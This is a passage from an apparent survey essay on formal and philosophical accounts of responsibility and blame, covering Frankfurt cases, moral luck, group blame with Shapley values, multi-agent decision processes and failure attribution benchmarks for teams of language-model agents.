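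Jones needs another reason to prefer the poison. Suppose he would hate being made to shoot, so that leaving the drink alone is worth only 8. If Smith's death were guaranteed, leaving the drink alone would still be worth 8, since Black would still make Jones shoot. If it were guaranteed instead that Jones doesn't shoot, the value would fall to 0, since Smith would live. The value rises to 10 only if both are guaranteed, so Jones intends both to kill Smith and to avoid shooting. Most people would presumably have some such preference, but it seems odd that a murderer's intention to kill should depend on having one.

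### The army and the voter

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend the zero degree of blameworthiness with an example they consider more realistic. Jones votes for Smith, and the army will install Smith if he loses. They think it reasonable that Jones has no blameworthiness for Smith's taking office if the army is certain to succeed. They add that no one could reasonably be certain of this, so in practice the degree will be low instead of zero.

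The voting example makes it easier to accept that Jones's degree of blameworthiness is zero, but partly because voting for someone is normally innocent. Poisoning someone is wrong even when another killer is waiting. A better defence is that the degree measures only how much Jones expected his act to raise the probability of Smith's death. If he was certain that Black would otherwise ensure the death, he expected no increase.

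The definition also applies to other outcomes, because an outcome can be any combination of events. For "Smith dies and Jones poisoned him", δ is 1 however sure Jones is about Black. For "Jones kills Smith", δ is again 0 if Jones is certain about Black, because Jones would otherwise have shot Smith. In Frankfurt's original version, where the backup plan produces the same act, Jones has any blame only for an outcome like "Jones does it without Black's help".

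This last outcome is close to a standard reply to Frankfurt, the "flicker of freedom". As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains it, Black must detect an early sign that Jones is about to decide the other way. Jones can give this sign or not, so he has a small alternative after all. A modeller could include this alternative by adding a variable for the sign. But the sign might be only a twitch, and Jones's blame for a murder surely does not depend on his not having twitched.

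One of Frankfurt's own cases counts more directly against the zero. A man has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He might panic, forget his decision and act purely out of fear. Or he might take note of the threat, know that he would have given in to it, and still act only on his original reasons. Frankfurt would excuse the man if he panicked, but thinks the threat doesn't change his responsibility if he acted only on his original reasons.

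The formula for blameworthiness gives these two the same degree, because refusing would have the same cost for both and would prevent the same harm. They differ in why they acted. Frankfurt's replacement for the principle depends on this difference, since it excuses people only if they acted as they did *only because* they could not have done otherwise. Neither the murderer who knows about Black nor the man who calmly ignores the threat meets that condition.

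Some philosophers reject Frankfurt's conclusion. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that his stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts from the commonsense view that responsibility requires alternatives. Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "W-defense", is that if we blame someone, we should be able to say what he should have done instead. In the poisoning story we can, because Jones should have left the drink alone, whatever Black did next. This is much harder in Frankfurt's version, where Black would have controlled the decision itself.

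### A tie-break that depends on the poison

Beckers finds the case "entirely unproblematic" once one writes down the equations. In his version, Jones has never heard of Black and believes that Smith's death depends entirely on the poison, so he meets the belief condition. The poisoning is also a cause of the death under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the NESS test and Beckers' own version of that test, so Jones is responsible.

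Beckers also uses Frankfurt's story against Braham and van Hees. In their framework, Black counts as a cause although he did nothing, like the assassin who planned to shoot in the afternoon but never fired. Braham and van Hees reply that the case is about Jones. Beckers is right that this reply does not defend a definition that gives the wrong answer about Black.

The case is a harder test of Beckers' definition if Jones is certain about Black. Smith's chance of dying is then 1 whatever Jones does, so Jones is responsible under Beckers' definition only if poisoning Smith was more likely to *cause* the death than not poisoning him. In the model above, poisoning was more likely to cause it. Not poisoning, like B's decision not to shoot in the loaded-gun example, is not a cause in Beckers' sense, because the direct link from poisoning to death counts as part of the longer path through Black.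 Jones's degree of responsibility is therefore α, the weight on causing the outcome.

We can now add a variable P for whether the poison reaches Smith's stomach, so that P = JP and SD = P ∨ JS. The route from poisoning to death then runs through P, which is not on the route through Black. Not poisoning becomes a cause of the death, so Jones would have caused it either way and is therefore no longer responsible.

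| Jones's probability that Black would succeed | Degree of blameworthiness | Beckers' degree without P | Beckers' degree with P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 + α | 1 + α |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 + α | 0.4 + 0.4α |
| 1 | 0 | α | 0 |

This is awkward for Beckers, who introduced the tie-break so that people who were certain of an outcome could not escape responsibility for it. A murderer should not be cleared of responsibility because the modeller chose to mention Smith's stomach.

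### Reasons, ill will and causal history

All these formulas evaluate Jones's act by intervening to set JP and computing what follows. The intervention overrides the equation for JP, which represents whatever led Jones to poison Smith. Many philosophical accounts of responsibility are mainly about that equation.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza illustrate their account with a car that has dual controls, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Sally steers to the right, but if she had tried to go anywhere else, her instructor would have turned the car to the right. Sally guides the car even though she cannot make it go elsewhere. For Fischer and Ravizza, this kind of control is enough for responsibility if the act comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and responds to reasons. When that mechanism operates, the agent must recognise reasons in an intelligible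 pattern, and there must be at least one good reason to do otherwise on which the agent would act.

Much of this fits into a causal model. Let M be 1 if Jones wants Smith dead and R be 1 if a policeman is in the room, and suppose that

JP = M ∧ ¬R

We can then set R to 1 while preventing Black from intervening. This Jones puts the poison back in his pocket, so he responds to at least one reason. A Jones with the equation JP = M would poison Smith even in front of the police. Ward and colleagues' policies already have this form.

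It is harder to represent whose mechanism it is. Two men may have the same equation, though one developed it growing up and the other acquired it when Black operated on his brain last night. To distinguish them, the model would have to include how each man acquired the equation and a rule for which histories make the mechanism his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar extension of the principle of alternate possibilities, under which a violent drunk is responsible because he could have chosen not to drink. A causal model would need a separate variable and epistemic state for that earlier choice.

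P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) starts instead from attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us. On his view, holding people responsible means being open to having these attitudes towards them. Later writers, including Nomy Arpaly, based blame on the quality of the agent's will. This explains why Black makes no difference to Jones's blameworthiness, since Jones shows Smith the same ill will with or without him.

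Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's epistemic state contains a utility function, which could represent ill will by assigning a positive value to Smith's death. But their formula for blameworthiness uses utilities only to measure costs, so the football fan's love of the match reduces his blame for letting someone die. On Strawson's view, we resent him precisely because he cares more about the match than about a life.

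A causal model could include a term for the weight the agent gives to the victim's welfare. It could even distinguish a man who is fond of Smith from one who wants him alive only until he repays a debt, because the second man would stop caring once Smith had paid. But the model would still need a standard for how much concern people owe each other, which is a moral claim that no intervention can test.

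Carolina Sartorio's account in *Causation and Free Will* (2016) is the best suited to causal models. She holds that whether someone acts freely depends only on the actual causes of the act, and Black is not among them. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, too, Black's readiness to intervene is not part of any cause of the death if we give it its own variable.

Sartorio also counts absences as causes, so she can include responsiveness to reasons in the actual history. In the model with the policeman, his absence (R = 0) is a but-for cause of the poisoning, because Jones would have stopped if the policeman had been there. If Jones would have gone ahead regardless, the absence is not a cause of his act. A formal version would mostly need to apply the definition of causation one step further back, to the causes of the act itself.

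But it would also have to say when a motive causes an act in the right way. When Louis's murderous thoughts make him lose control of the car and hit his uncle, the thoughts are a cause of the death by any of the definitions, but they don't make the collision something he did freely.

### Luck

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams raised the problem of "moral luck" in two papers in 1976. We tend to think people should answer only for what they control, yet as Nagel observed, we judge them for results, for how they behave in situations they did not choose, and for characters they did not give themselves. For example, if Smith had knocked over his glass, Jones would have been guilty of attempted murder instead of murder.

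The formalisms easily isolate luck in results. Jones, like the two drunk drivers, has the same degree of blameworthiness whatever the outcome, but under Beckers' definition he is not responsible for a death if Smith survives.

Luck in circumstances is harder to isolate, because it affects blameworthiness itself. If Jones happens to overhear Black's plan and becomes certain that it will work, his degree of blameworthiness falls from 1 to 0, though he has done nothing to deserve this. Luck in character would enter through his utility function and the equation for his act. A causal model can show which background facts a verdict depends on, and one could vary those facts systematically to measure how much the verdict depends on luck. This would not solve Nagel's problem of whether the verdict *ought* to depend on them.

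Williams's example is harder to formalize. A painter modelled on Gauguin leaves his family to pursue his art, and whether he can justify this to himself depends on whether he becomes a great painter. One can calculate his chance of success beforehand, but Williams argues that the justification isn't available until he succeeds. A definition based on prior probabilities cannot express this without adding a separate judgment made afterwards.

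### Calling a machine responsible

Frankfurt noted that a machine programmed to do the same thing could take Black's place. Beckers' definition is meant to apply even when a machine takes Jones's place. Beckers treats an AI system as having control over any act that results from its program operating correctly.

Suppose that Jones is a robot and that Black's backup plan is to rewrite its program. If Black does so, the new program runs correctly and the robot shoots Smith. By Beckers' condition, the robot has as much control over the shooting as it would have had over the poisoning. But the human story is about the difference between acting for one's own reasons and acting on Black's. One could reply that the new program is not the robot's own, but then the definition needs an account of ownership, as Fischer and Ravizza's does.

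Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be responsible at all. On this view, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an act and regard the act as its own, which requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's output. The model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and draws one at random, so its output varies, but Keshet does not count the draw as a choice. Keshet instead places responsibility with the designers, deployers, users and institutions.

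Keshet is surely right that randomness is not choice, but the claim that models only reproduce statistical patterns is weaker. Keshet describes training as predicting human text, with sampling only once the model is in use, but developers also train models by reinforcement learning on the models' own sampled outputs. Keshet also says that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. One could test whether the model can reconcile them by showing it both answers. If Keshet would dismiss a good reconciliation as more simulation, the argument rests on a theory of meaning rather than on how these systems generate text.

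List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a more modest standard. A system has free will if it is an agent with goals and something like beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its acts through those goals and beliefs. The test is whether treating the system as such an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than any other description. A thermostat fails because a mechanical explanation is just as good. More complex AI systems may pass, and List argues that calling them "just algorithms" is no objection, because people are also made of parts that do not think.

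Unlike Frankfurt, List requires alternatives, but finds them at the level at which we describe agents. A program may have only one possible next step given the exact state of the hardware, yet have several options given only its goals and beliefs. List's test of control requires that the agent would not have acted without the relevant mental state, which is a problem in Frankfurt's original case because Black would have produced the same act anyway. But List says to hold other things fixed, and we could take this to include Black's inactivity, as the Halpern-Pearl definition does.

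Even so, List does not think free will is enough for moral responsibility. A great ape may have free will and still be unable to think in moral terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly gives the capacity to evaluate reasons for acting as an example of what a moral agent might need. An AI system could therefore choose freely in List's sense without being a proper object of blame.

This suggests a limited reading of Beckers' definition, in which calling a machine "responsible" would mean that its act caused the outcome and that it represented a better alternative as available. Engineers can use this reading to design and compare systems whether or not Keshet is right, and Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame. But this reading gives nobody a reason to resent the machine, and it does not relieve the people who built or deployed the machine of responsibility.

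### The overseer with one button

Organisations often assign responsibility for an autonomous system to a person who watches it and can intervene. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how responsible such people feel when software limits what they can do. They analysed data from 274 people who each watched ten videos of a delivery drone flying. Every flight ran into trouble, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of these selectable. Participants could also reject them all, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

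In the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that they had been responsible for it. Those with one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and these three groups did not reliably differ. The number of actions also affected how far participants thought they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it, but not how responsible they held the developer. Faas and colleagues are inconsistent about how responsible participants held the AI system. They report no change in the abstract, but a difference between the groups with one and six actions in the results.

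None of the available actions would have saved the drone, so participants' feelings of responsibility did not depend on real alternatives. They may have depended on alternatives that participants believed they had, as the formal definitions would predict. But Frankfurt's account could also explain the result, because people with a single button could say they pressed it only because there was no other. Separating the two explanations would require telling some participants beforehand that every button leads to a crash, and checking whether those with more than one button then felt less responsible.

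Restricting people to one selectable action improved their decisions in the first nine flights, but giving them two instead of six brought no reliable improvement. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to keep a "pseudo-choice" so that a person remains nominally in charge. The last flight suggests that such a choice could still make people feel responsible, because those with two useless buttons felt about as responsible for the crash as those with six.

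## A hundred fishermen and the blame of groups

A hundred fishermen live beside a lake. If ten or more of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too, and all the fish die. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use this "tragedy of the commons" to show where the individual degree of blameworthiness fails. No fisherman thought his own catch would make any real difference, so δ is close to 0 for each of them, although together they killed the fish. Their beliefs were accurate, so judging them by what they should have believed, as with the doctor who never read the drug warning, doesn't change the result.

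In 1980 Dennis Thompson named this kind of difficulty the "problem of many hands". A group is clearly responsible for an outcome, but it is hard to say which members are responsible and to what degree. Friedenberg and Halpern first calculate the group's blameworthiness and then divide it among the members.

### What the group could have arranged

On their account, a group is blameworthy to the extent that it could have coordinated on something better at an acceptable cost. The fishermen might have lobbied for a legal limit on catches or paid for sensors to monitor each boat. A causal model of all the ways to organise a hundred people would be hopelessly complicated, so the definition leaves out the details. It compares the group's actual epistemic state with another that a coordinated effort would have produced, and attaches a cost to that effort:

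group blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost)/N

Here δ is how much the effort would have reduced the probability of the outcome. As in the formula for individuals, N sets how much costs matter, and one takes the highest result over all the alternatives.

Suppose sensors would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 99% to 9%, at an extra cost of 200, and N = 1,000. The group's degree of blameworthiness is then 0.9 × 800/1,000 = 0.72. If no two fishermen spoke the same language, the extra cost might be 950, which would lower the degree to 0.045. The degree doesn't depend on whether the fishermen would have wanted to pay for sensors.

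### Dividing the blame

Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms for dividing a group's blameworthiness among its members:

- **Efficiency.** The members' degrees add up to the degree of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Renaming the members does not change the degrees, so people in identical positions get the same degree.
- **Strong monotonicity.** If a person adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every subgroup in one situation as in another, that person's degree is at least as high in the first situation.

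H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only one rule, the Shapley value, satisfies all three. Each person's share is the amount they add when members join the group one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose that if each could act only alone, Ada's degree of blameworthiness would be 0.2 and Ben's would be 0.4, and that as a group their degree is 1.

| Order of joining | Ada adds | Ben adds |
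|---|---|---|
| Ada, then Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ben, then Ada | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Acting separately, Ada accounts for 0.2 of the total blame and Ben for 0.4. The rule splits the remaining 0.4 equally between them, so Ada gets 0.4 and Ben gets 0.6.

### Seven votes on a bill

A committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Five members vote no, perhaps to please their constituents, and the bill fails. Before the vote, the first member believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any *n* members could apply social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, and raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5*n* percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000.

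Given her beliefs, pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's chance of passing from 54% to nearly 100%, so δ = 0.453. Friedenberg and Halpern don't state N, but N = 5,000 reproduces their figures. The pressure costs 700, so the group's degree of blameworthiness is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390. Each other member in the table differs from the first in only one respect.

| Member | Difference from the first member | Group's degree | Member's degree |
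|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Second | Changing her vote would cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Third | Pressure adds only 3*n* points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Fourth | Pressure costs 150 each | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| Fifth | Others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| Sixth | She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

If the seven members shared the 0.390 equally, each would get 0.056. The first member gets more because she could have changed a vote that was certain to be no. If all seven apply pressure, her vote hardly matters and isn't worth 2,000. But if she acts alone or with one colleague, changing it is the best option, so she adds more to small subgroups than the others do.

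The second member loses so little by changing her vote that doing so is the best option in subgroups of up to four, which raises her degree to 0.120. The group's degree stays at 0.390 because pressure alone would still be the best option for the full committee.

The sixth member estimated that her vote gave the bill an 82% chance of passing, so the group had less left to achieve. She could only help pressure the others, which anyone else could have done equally well. Her blameworthiness of 0.022 is one-seventh of the group's 0.157.

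The third member's result is more surprising. She was less confident than the first member that pressure would persuade the others, and this makes the group less blameworthy but makes her more blameworthy, since her own vote matters more if the others are hard to persuade.

### Beliefs, costs and a stew

A committee has no epistemic state of its own, so Friedenberg and Halpern allow its blameworthiness to be calculated from one member's beliefs or from society's view of what a reasonable person would have believed. For the same failed vote, the group's degree of blameworthiness is 0.317 by the third member's beliefs and 0.560 by the fifth's. Efficiency also guarantees that the members' degrees add up to the group's only when all are calculated from the same beliefs. The six members' degrees in the table add up to 0.487, which is not the group's degree by anyone's beliefs.

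The costs are even harder to establish. A hundred fishermen form about 10³⁰ subgroups, and the definition needs costs for each of them, though treating the fishermen as interchangeable would reduce this to a hundred cases. A larger difficulty is that nobody tried to coordinate, so there is no record of what coordination would have cost. A fisherman who never spoke to his neighbours can sincerely say that he thought coordination was impossible, and the group's degree of blameworthiness is then close to zero according to his beliefs.

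The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility cannot always be divided. A stew's flavour may come from the way its ingredients combine, with no ingredient contributing a definite part. Friedenberg and Halpern think he would reject the Efficiency axiom. Suppose two people could have prevented a disaster together, but neither could have done anything alone. Efficiency and Symmetry give each person half the group's degree of blameworthiness, and the half reflects only the number of people in the group. Cooper seems right that this tells us little about either person. Still, a court that has to divide damages needs a rule, and Friedenberg and Halpern cite work by Ferey and Dehez in which the Shapley value agreed well with some earlier rulings on successive wrongdoers.

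Another problem is that if all hundred fishermen are alike, Efficiency and Symmetry limit each man's degree of blameworthiness to 1/100, even though the account was designed to avoid individual degrees close to zero. It does at least give the group a high degree, and the individual degrees no longer approach zero as the fishermen become more certain about one another.

The same happens with votes. If the voters know how everyone will vote and coordination is free, the only voter in a 1–0 election gets 1 and each winner in a 100–99 election gets 1/100. Chockler and Halpern had hoped the Shapley value would separate these cases. But in the elections Mr B won, the Shapley value gives his supporters the same shares as rescaling their degrees to add up to one, so the shares again depend only on the number of supporters. The margin of victory would matter only through costs, since it is harder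 to win over six people than one.

Beckers' degree of responsibility would instead be about α for each fisherman, however large the group, because each man's overfishing was a cause of the loss and his restraint would not have been. Friedenberg and Halpern blame the fishermen for failing to organise, while Beckers holds them responsible for taking part in the overfishing. Most people would probably blame them for both.

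### Agents who act repeatedly

Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one act, whereas robots and software agents usually make a long series of decisions that affect one another. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams in a Markov decision process where several agents choose at every step. They seek to explain the shortfall between the team's expected reward and the best it could have achieved. A subgroup's value is how much it could have improved the result by changing its own policies while everyone else kept theirs.

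An example shows why the Shapley value can go wrong here. Robots A and B are clearing a flat. Moving the piano takes both robots and is worth 10, but A stands idle. B can wait at the piano, which achieves nothing, or carry boxes, which is worth 2 whatever A does.

If B waits, it could have added 2 by itself but nothing once A had joined in, so its Shapley share is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. If B carries boxes, it could not have done better alone, but helping at the piano would have added 8 if A had joined in. Its share is then (0 + 8)/2 = 4, so B gets more blame for carrying boxes than for waiting, even though carrying boxes is more useful.

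Triantafyllou and his colleagues want to rule this out with "performance monotonicity", which requires that an agent's blame never rise when the agent switches to a policy that helps the team at least as much as its old one, given what the others do. They prove that no method can meet this requirement and also divide the whole shortfall, treat equal contributors equally and give no blame to agents who could not have improved anything.

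One could blame each agent only for the improvement it could have made alone. This satisfies performance monotonicity, but it assigns no blame when B carries boxes, although the team is 8 short of its best. They propose a compromise called "average participation". It splits the improvement each subgroup could have made equally among the members who could make a difference in at least one subgroup, then averages over all subgroups.

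| Method | B's blame if it waits | B's blame if it carries boxes | Total blame if B carries boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from acting alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Average participation | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Average participation rewards B for carrying boxes but leaves two-thirds of the shortfall unassigned. It also guarantees performance monotonicity only when the change of policy doesn't alter which agents could make a difference. In a simulation where one agent steered and another could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so, average participation gave the second agent the least blame when its model of the first was correct, but the Shapley value did not.

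Investigators may also have to estimate the agents' policies from records. In the experiments, calculating Shapley values from a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, in the spirit of William Blackstone's maxim that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. The drawback is that more of the blame goes unassigned as the evidence gets weaker.

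### An assassin with a second chance

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), by the same three researchers, considers particular outcomes instead of average performance. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and his policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. He poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies.

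They apply a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure that counts every act in the cause and every act held fixed. The first poisoning is decisive only if we hold fixed that he did not poison the water at the second chance, so the measure counts two acts and his degree of responsibility is 1/2. If he had planned only one attempt, it would have been 1. He can therefore halve his responsibility by resolving to try again if he fails. The version used earlier for the committee votes does not have this fault, because it doesn't count acts that keep their actual values. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix theirs by leaving an agent's own held-fixed acts out of the count.

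In their other example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the wine. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

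The repair starts from a but-for cause, which may combine several acts. One of these acts counts as part of the actual cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined scenario. Otherwise it is just a condition of that scenario. Under this rule, the assassin's poisoning of the wine is the only cause of the death. In the earlier story, the first poisoning of the water is a cause and the second chance is a condition.

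To see how often the definitions disagree, the researchers analysed 250 simulated card games between two teams of two. When each player had six cards, and each team therefore made twelve choices, in at least half the games the modified Halpern-Pearl definition included two or more choices that failed the information test. The disagreement is therefore common, but the researchers used their own test as the standard and did not ask people which choices were causes.

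### What an agent could have guaranteed

Other researchers ask whether an agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates this with two factories on a river, where 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish. Both factories dump all the pollutant they have.

| Factory A has | Factory B has | Who could have guaranteed that the fish lived? |
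|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | Each of them |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither |

If each factory has 20 kilograms and they decide simultaneously, neither is responsible for the dead fish. Jiang and Naumov call this a "responsibility gap". The hundred fishermen are in the same position, since no single fisherman could have guaranteed that the lake survived.

Making people decide in turn can narrow the gap, which is one purpose of "give way" signs. If A holds back and B then dumps its 20 kilograms, B is responsible because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps first, nobody is responsible for the deaths, but A could have made sure that somebody would be responsible for any deaths. Jiang and Naumov call A's responsibility "second-order" and extend the idea to higher orders. They prove that if *n* agents each act once in turn, at least one is responsible for a bad outcome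 at order *n* or lower.

That theorem is less reassuring in the fishing example. Suppose the fishermen choose in turn, each sees the earlier choices, and all hundred overfish. The last fisherman could have saved the fish only if exactly nine others had overfished before him. If we repeat this reasoning backwards, nobody is responsible until the 91st order, at which the first ten fishermen are, and a court probably couldn't do much with responsibility of that order.

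Changing the order can also spread responsibility too widely. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman and two men that must present a couple in matching colours. If all three choose independently and wear different colours, nobody is responsible. If the woman chooses first, both men are responsible, since either could have matched her. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible. Even when each agent acts once in a fixed order, checking whether a procedure can leave nobody responsible, or more than one agent responsible, is generally believed to be harder than any problem in NP.

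Some procedures can leave no one responsible, whatever order people decide in. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible, because neither could have guaranteed clemency, even though each refusal was enough to ensure the execution. Jiang and Naumov note that both are responsible in another sense, that of "seeing to it" that something happens. That seems the better verdict, and it fits the NESS test, under which each refusal is a cause. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) gives a case with the opposite result, in which a missile launch needs a president and two officers. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented the launch.

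The agent's knowledge also matters. Someone who could have stopped a bomb by cutting the right one of two wires had a successful strategy in one sense, but had no way to know which wire to cut. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), Baier, Funke and Majumdar criticise an earlier definition for requiring the strategy to work only in the actual situation. They require it to work in every situation the agent could not tell apart from the actual one. They also define a causal kind of responsibility without this requirement.

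Neither kind records everything about how the outcome happened. When Suzy and Billy both throw rocks and Suzy's hits first, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0 in a causal model that records the hits. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) reports that the game-based measure of causal responsibility gives them 1/2 each. The terminology obscures this difference. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) point out in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* that researchers use "causal responsibility" both for what an agent's strategies could have achieved and for what its acts actually contributed. Karimian, Khan and Lesperance treat the two separately and then combine them in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*.

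Guarantees are also rare when outcomes depend on chance. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore return to probabilities and the Shapley value. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and neither brakes. The first would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance, and one car stopping would have been enough to prevent the crash. Braking together would have reduced the chance of a crash from 1 to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The shares are

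first car: ½ × 0.8 + ½ × (0.88 − 0.4) = 0.64

second car: ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (0.88 − 0.8) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The car with the better chance of stopping is more responsible because it gave up a better chance to prevent the crash. Mu and Najib get the same shares by calculating from what each car's driving made unavoidable.

This is reasonable if the difference comes from the ice. But if the first car's owner had let its brakes wear out until it too had only a 40% chance of stopping, its share would fall to 0.32 and the other car's would rise to 0.32. To prevent neglect from reducing blame, the model would have to include the earlier decision not to repair the brakes.

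## Failed teams of language-model agents

A team of language-model agents has to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. One agent runs code that correctly returns Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team submits the wrong answer. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses the case to show that knowing where an agent got its information isn't enough.

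In a team of language-model agents, the models take turns searching the web, running code or writing messages, sometimes for more than a hundred steps. When the team fails, engineers try to identify which agent and which step were responsible. They call this "failure attribution", and it applies causal ideas about responsibility to AI systems already in use.

### Labelling the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 teams. It applies a but-for test to single steps. A mistake qualifies as a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct action would have turned failure into success, and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

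The definition is unclear about how agents act after a mistake is corrected. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive even if another agent fixed it, because a run with no later mistakes would succeed. If the agents instead carry on as they normally would, correcting a harmless mistake does not change the outcome, so that mistake is not decisive. But if two mistakes are each enough to ruin the run, neither is decisive, because correcting one leaves the other. The but-for test fails in the same way for the 11–0 vote.

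Nobody reran the corrected runs. Three experts divided up the logs and named an agent, a step and a reason for each. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, discussed those until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours in total.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the errors. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 8.7% of the time, which is worse than picking a step at random (11.6%). It found the right step most often, 14.2% of the time, when it went through the log one step at a time. These averages give equal weight to teams designed by an algorithm and teams designed by hand, and to tests with and without the correct answer to the team's task.

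A failed run may often have no single step that is the right one to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 289 runs in which three experts independently marked every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. Experts may disagree about what the correct action was. For example, one may think the team should have searched the web first, while another accepts starting with code. Without a correct action, there is nothing to replace the mistake with.

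These figures probably overstate disagreement about the decisive error, because the experts could mark any number of steps, including minor ones. For another benchmark, TraceElephant, labellers had to name the component mainly responsible and the step where the failure began. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports their agreement before discussion as 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

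### Accuracy in late 2026

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran ten earlier methods alongside their own on all 184 Who&When failures, and gave every method the correct answer to the team's task. Their method, CoLFA, starts from the team's final answer and traces back through handoffs between agents and recurring numbers or phrases. A language model then reads the connected steps in detail and the whole run in outline.

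| Method | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | GLM-5.3-Flash | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Whole log at once | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |

CoLFA is still much less accurate on longer runs. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it found the right step in 54.8% of the runs by algorithm-designed teams, which average about nine steps, but in only 29.3% of the runs by the hand-designed team, which average 52. On a different benchmark, whose runs average 156 steps, it found the right step in 23.6%, this time without being given the correct answers. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares on both parts of Who&When, so CoLFA may not be the most accurate method.

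Some methods score much higher on errors that researchers planted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that found the right step in 90.9% of text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) reports that this benchmark was built by injecting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This gives the labels a causal basis that reading a log cannot provide. When Duan and colleagues trained and tested the same method on TraceElephant's natural failures, it found the right step in only 27.1% of them.

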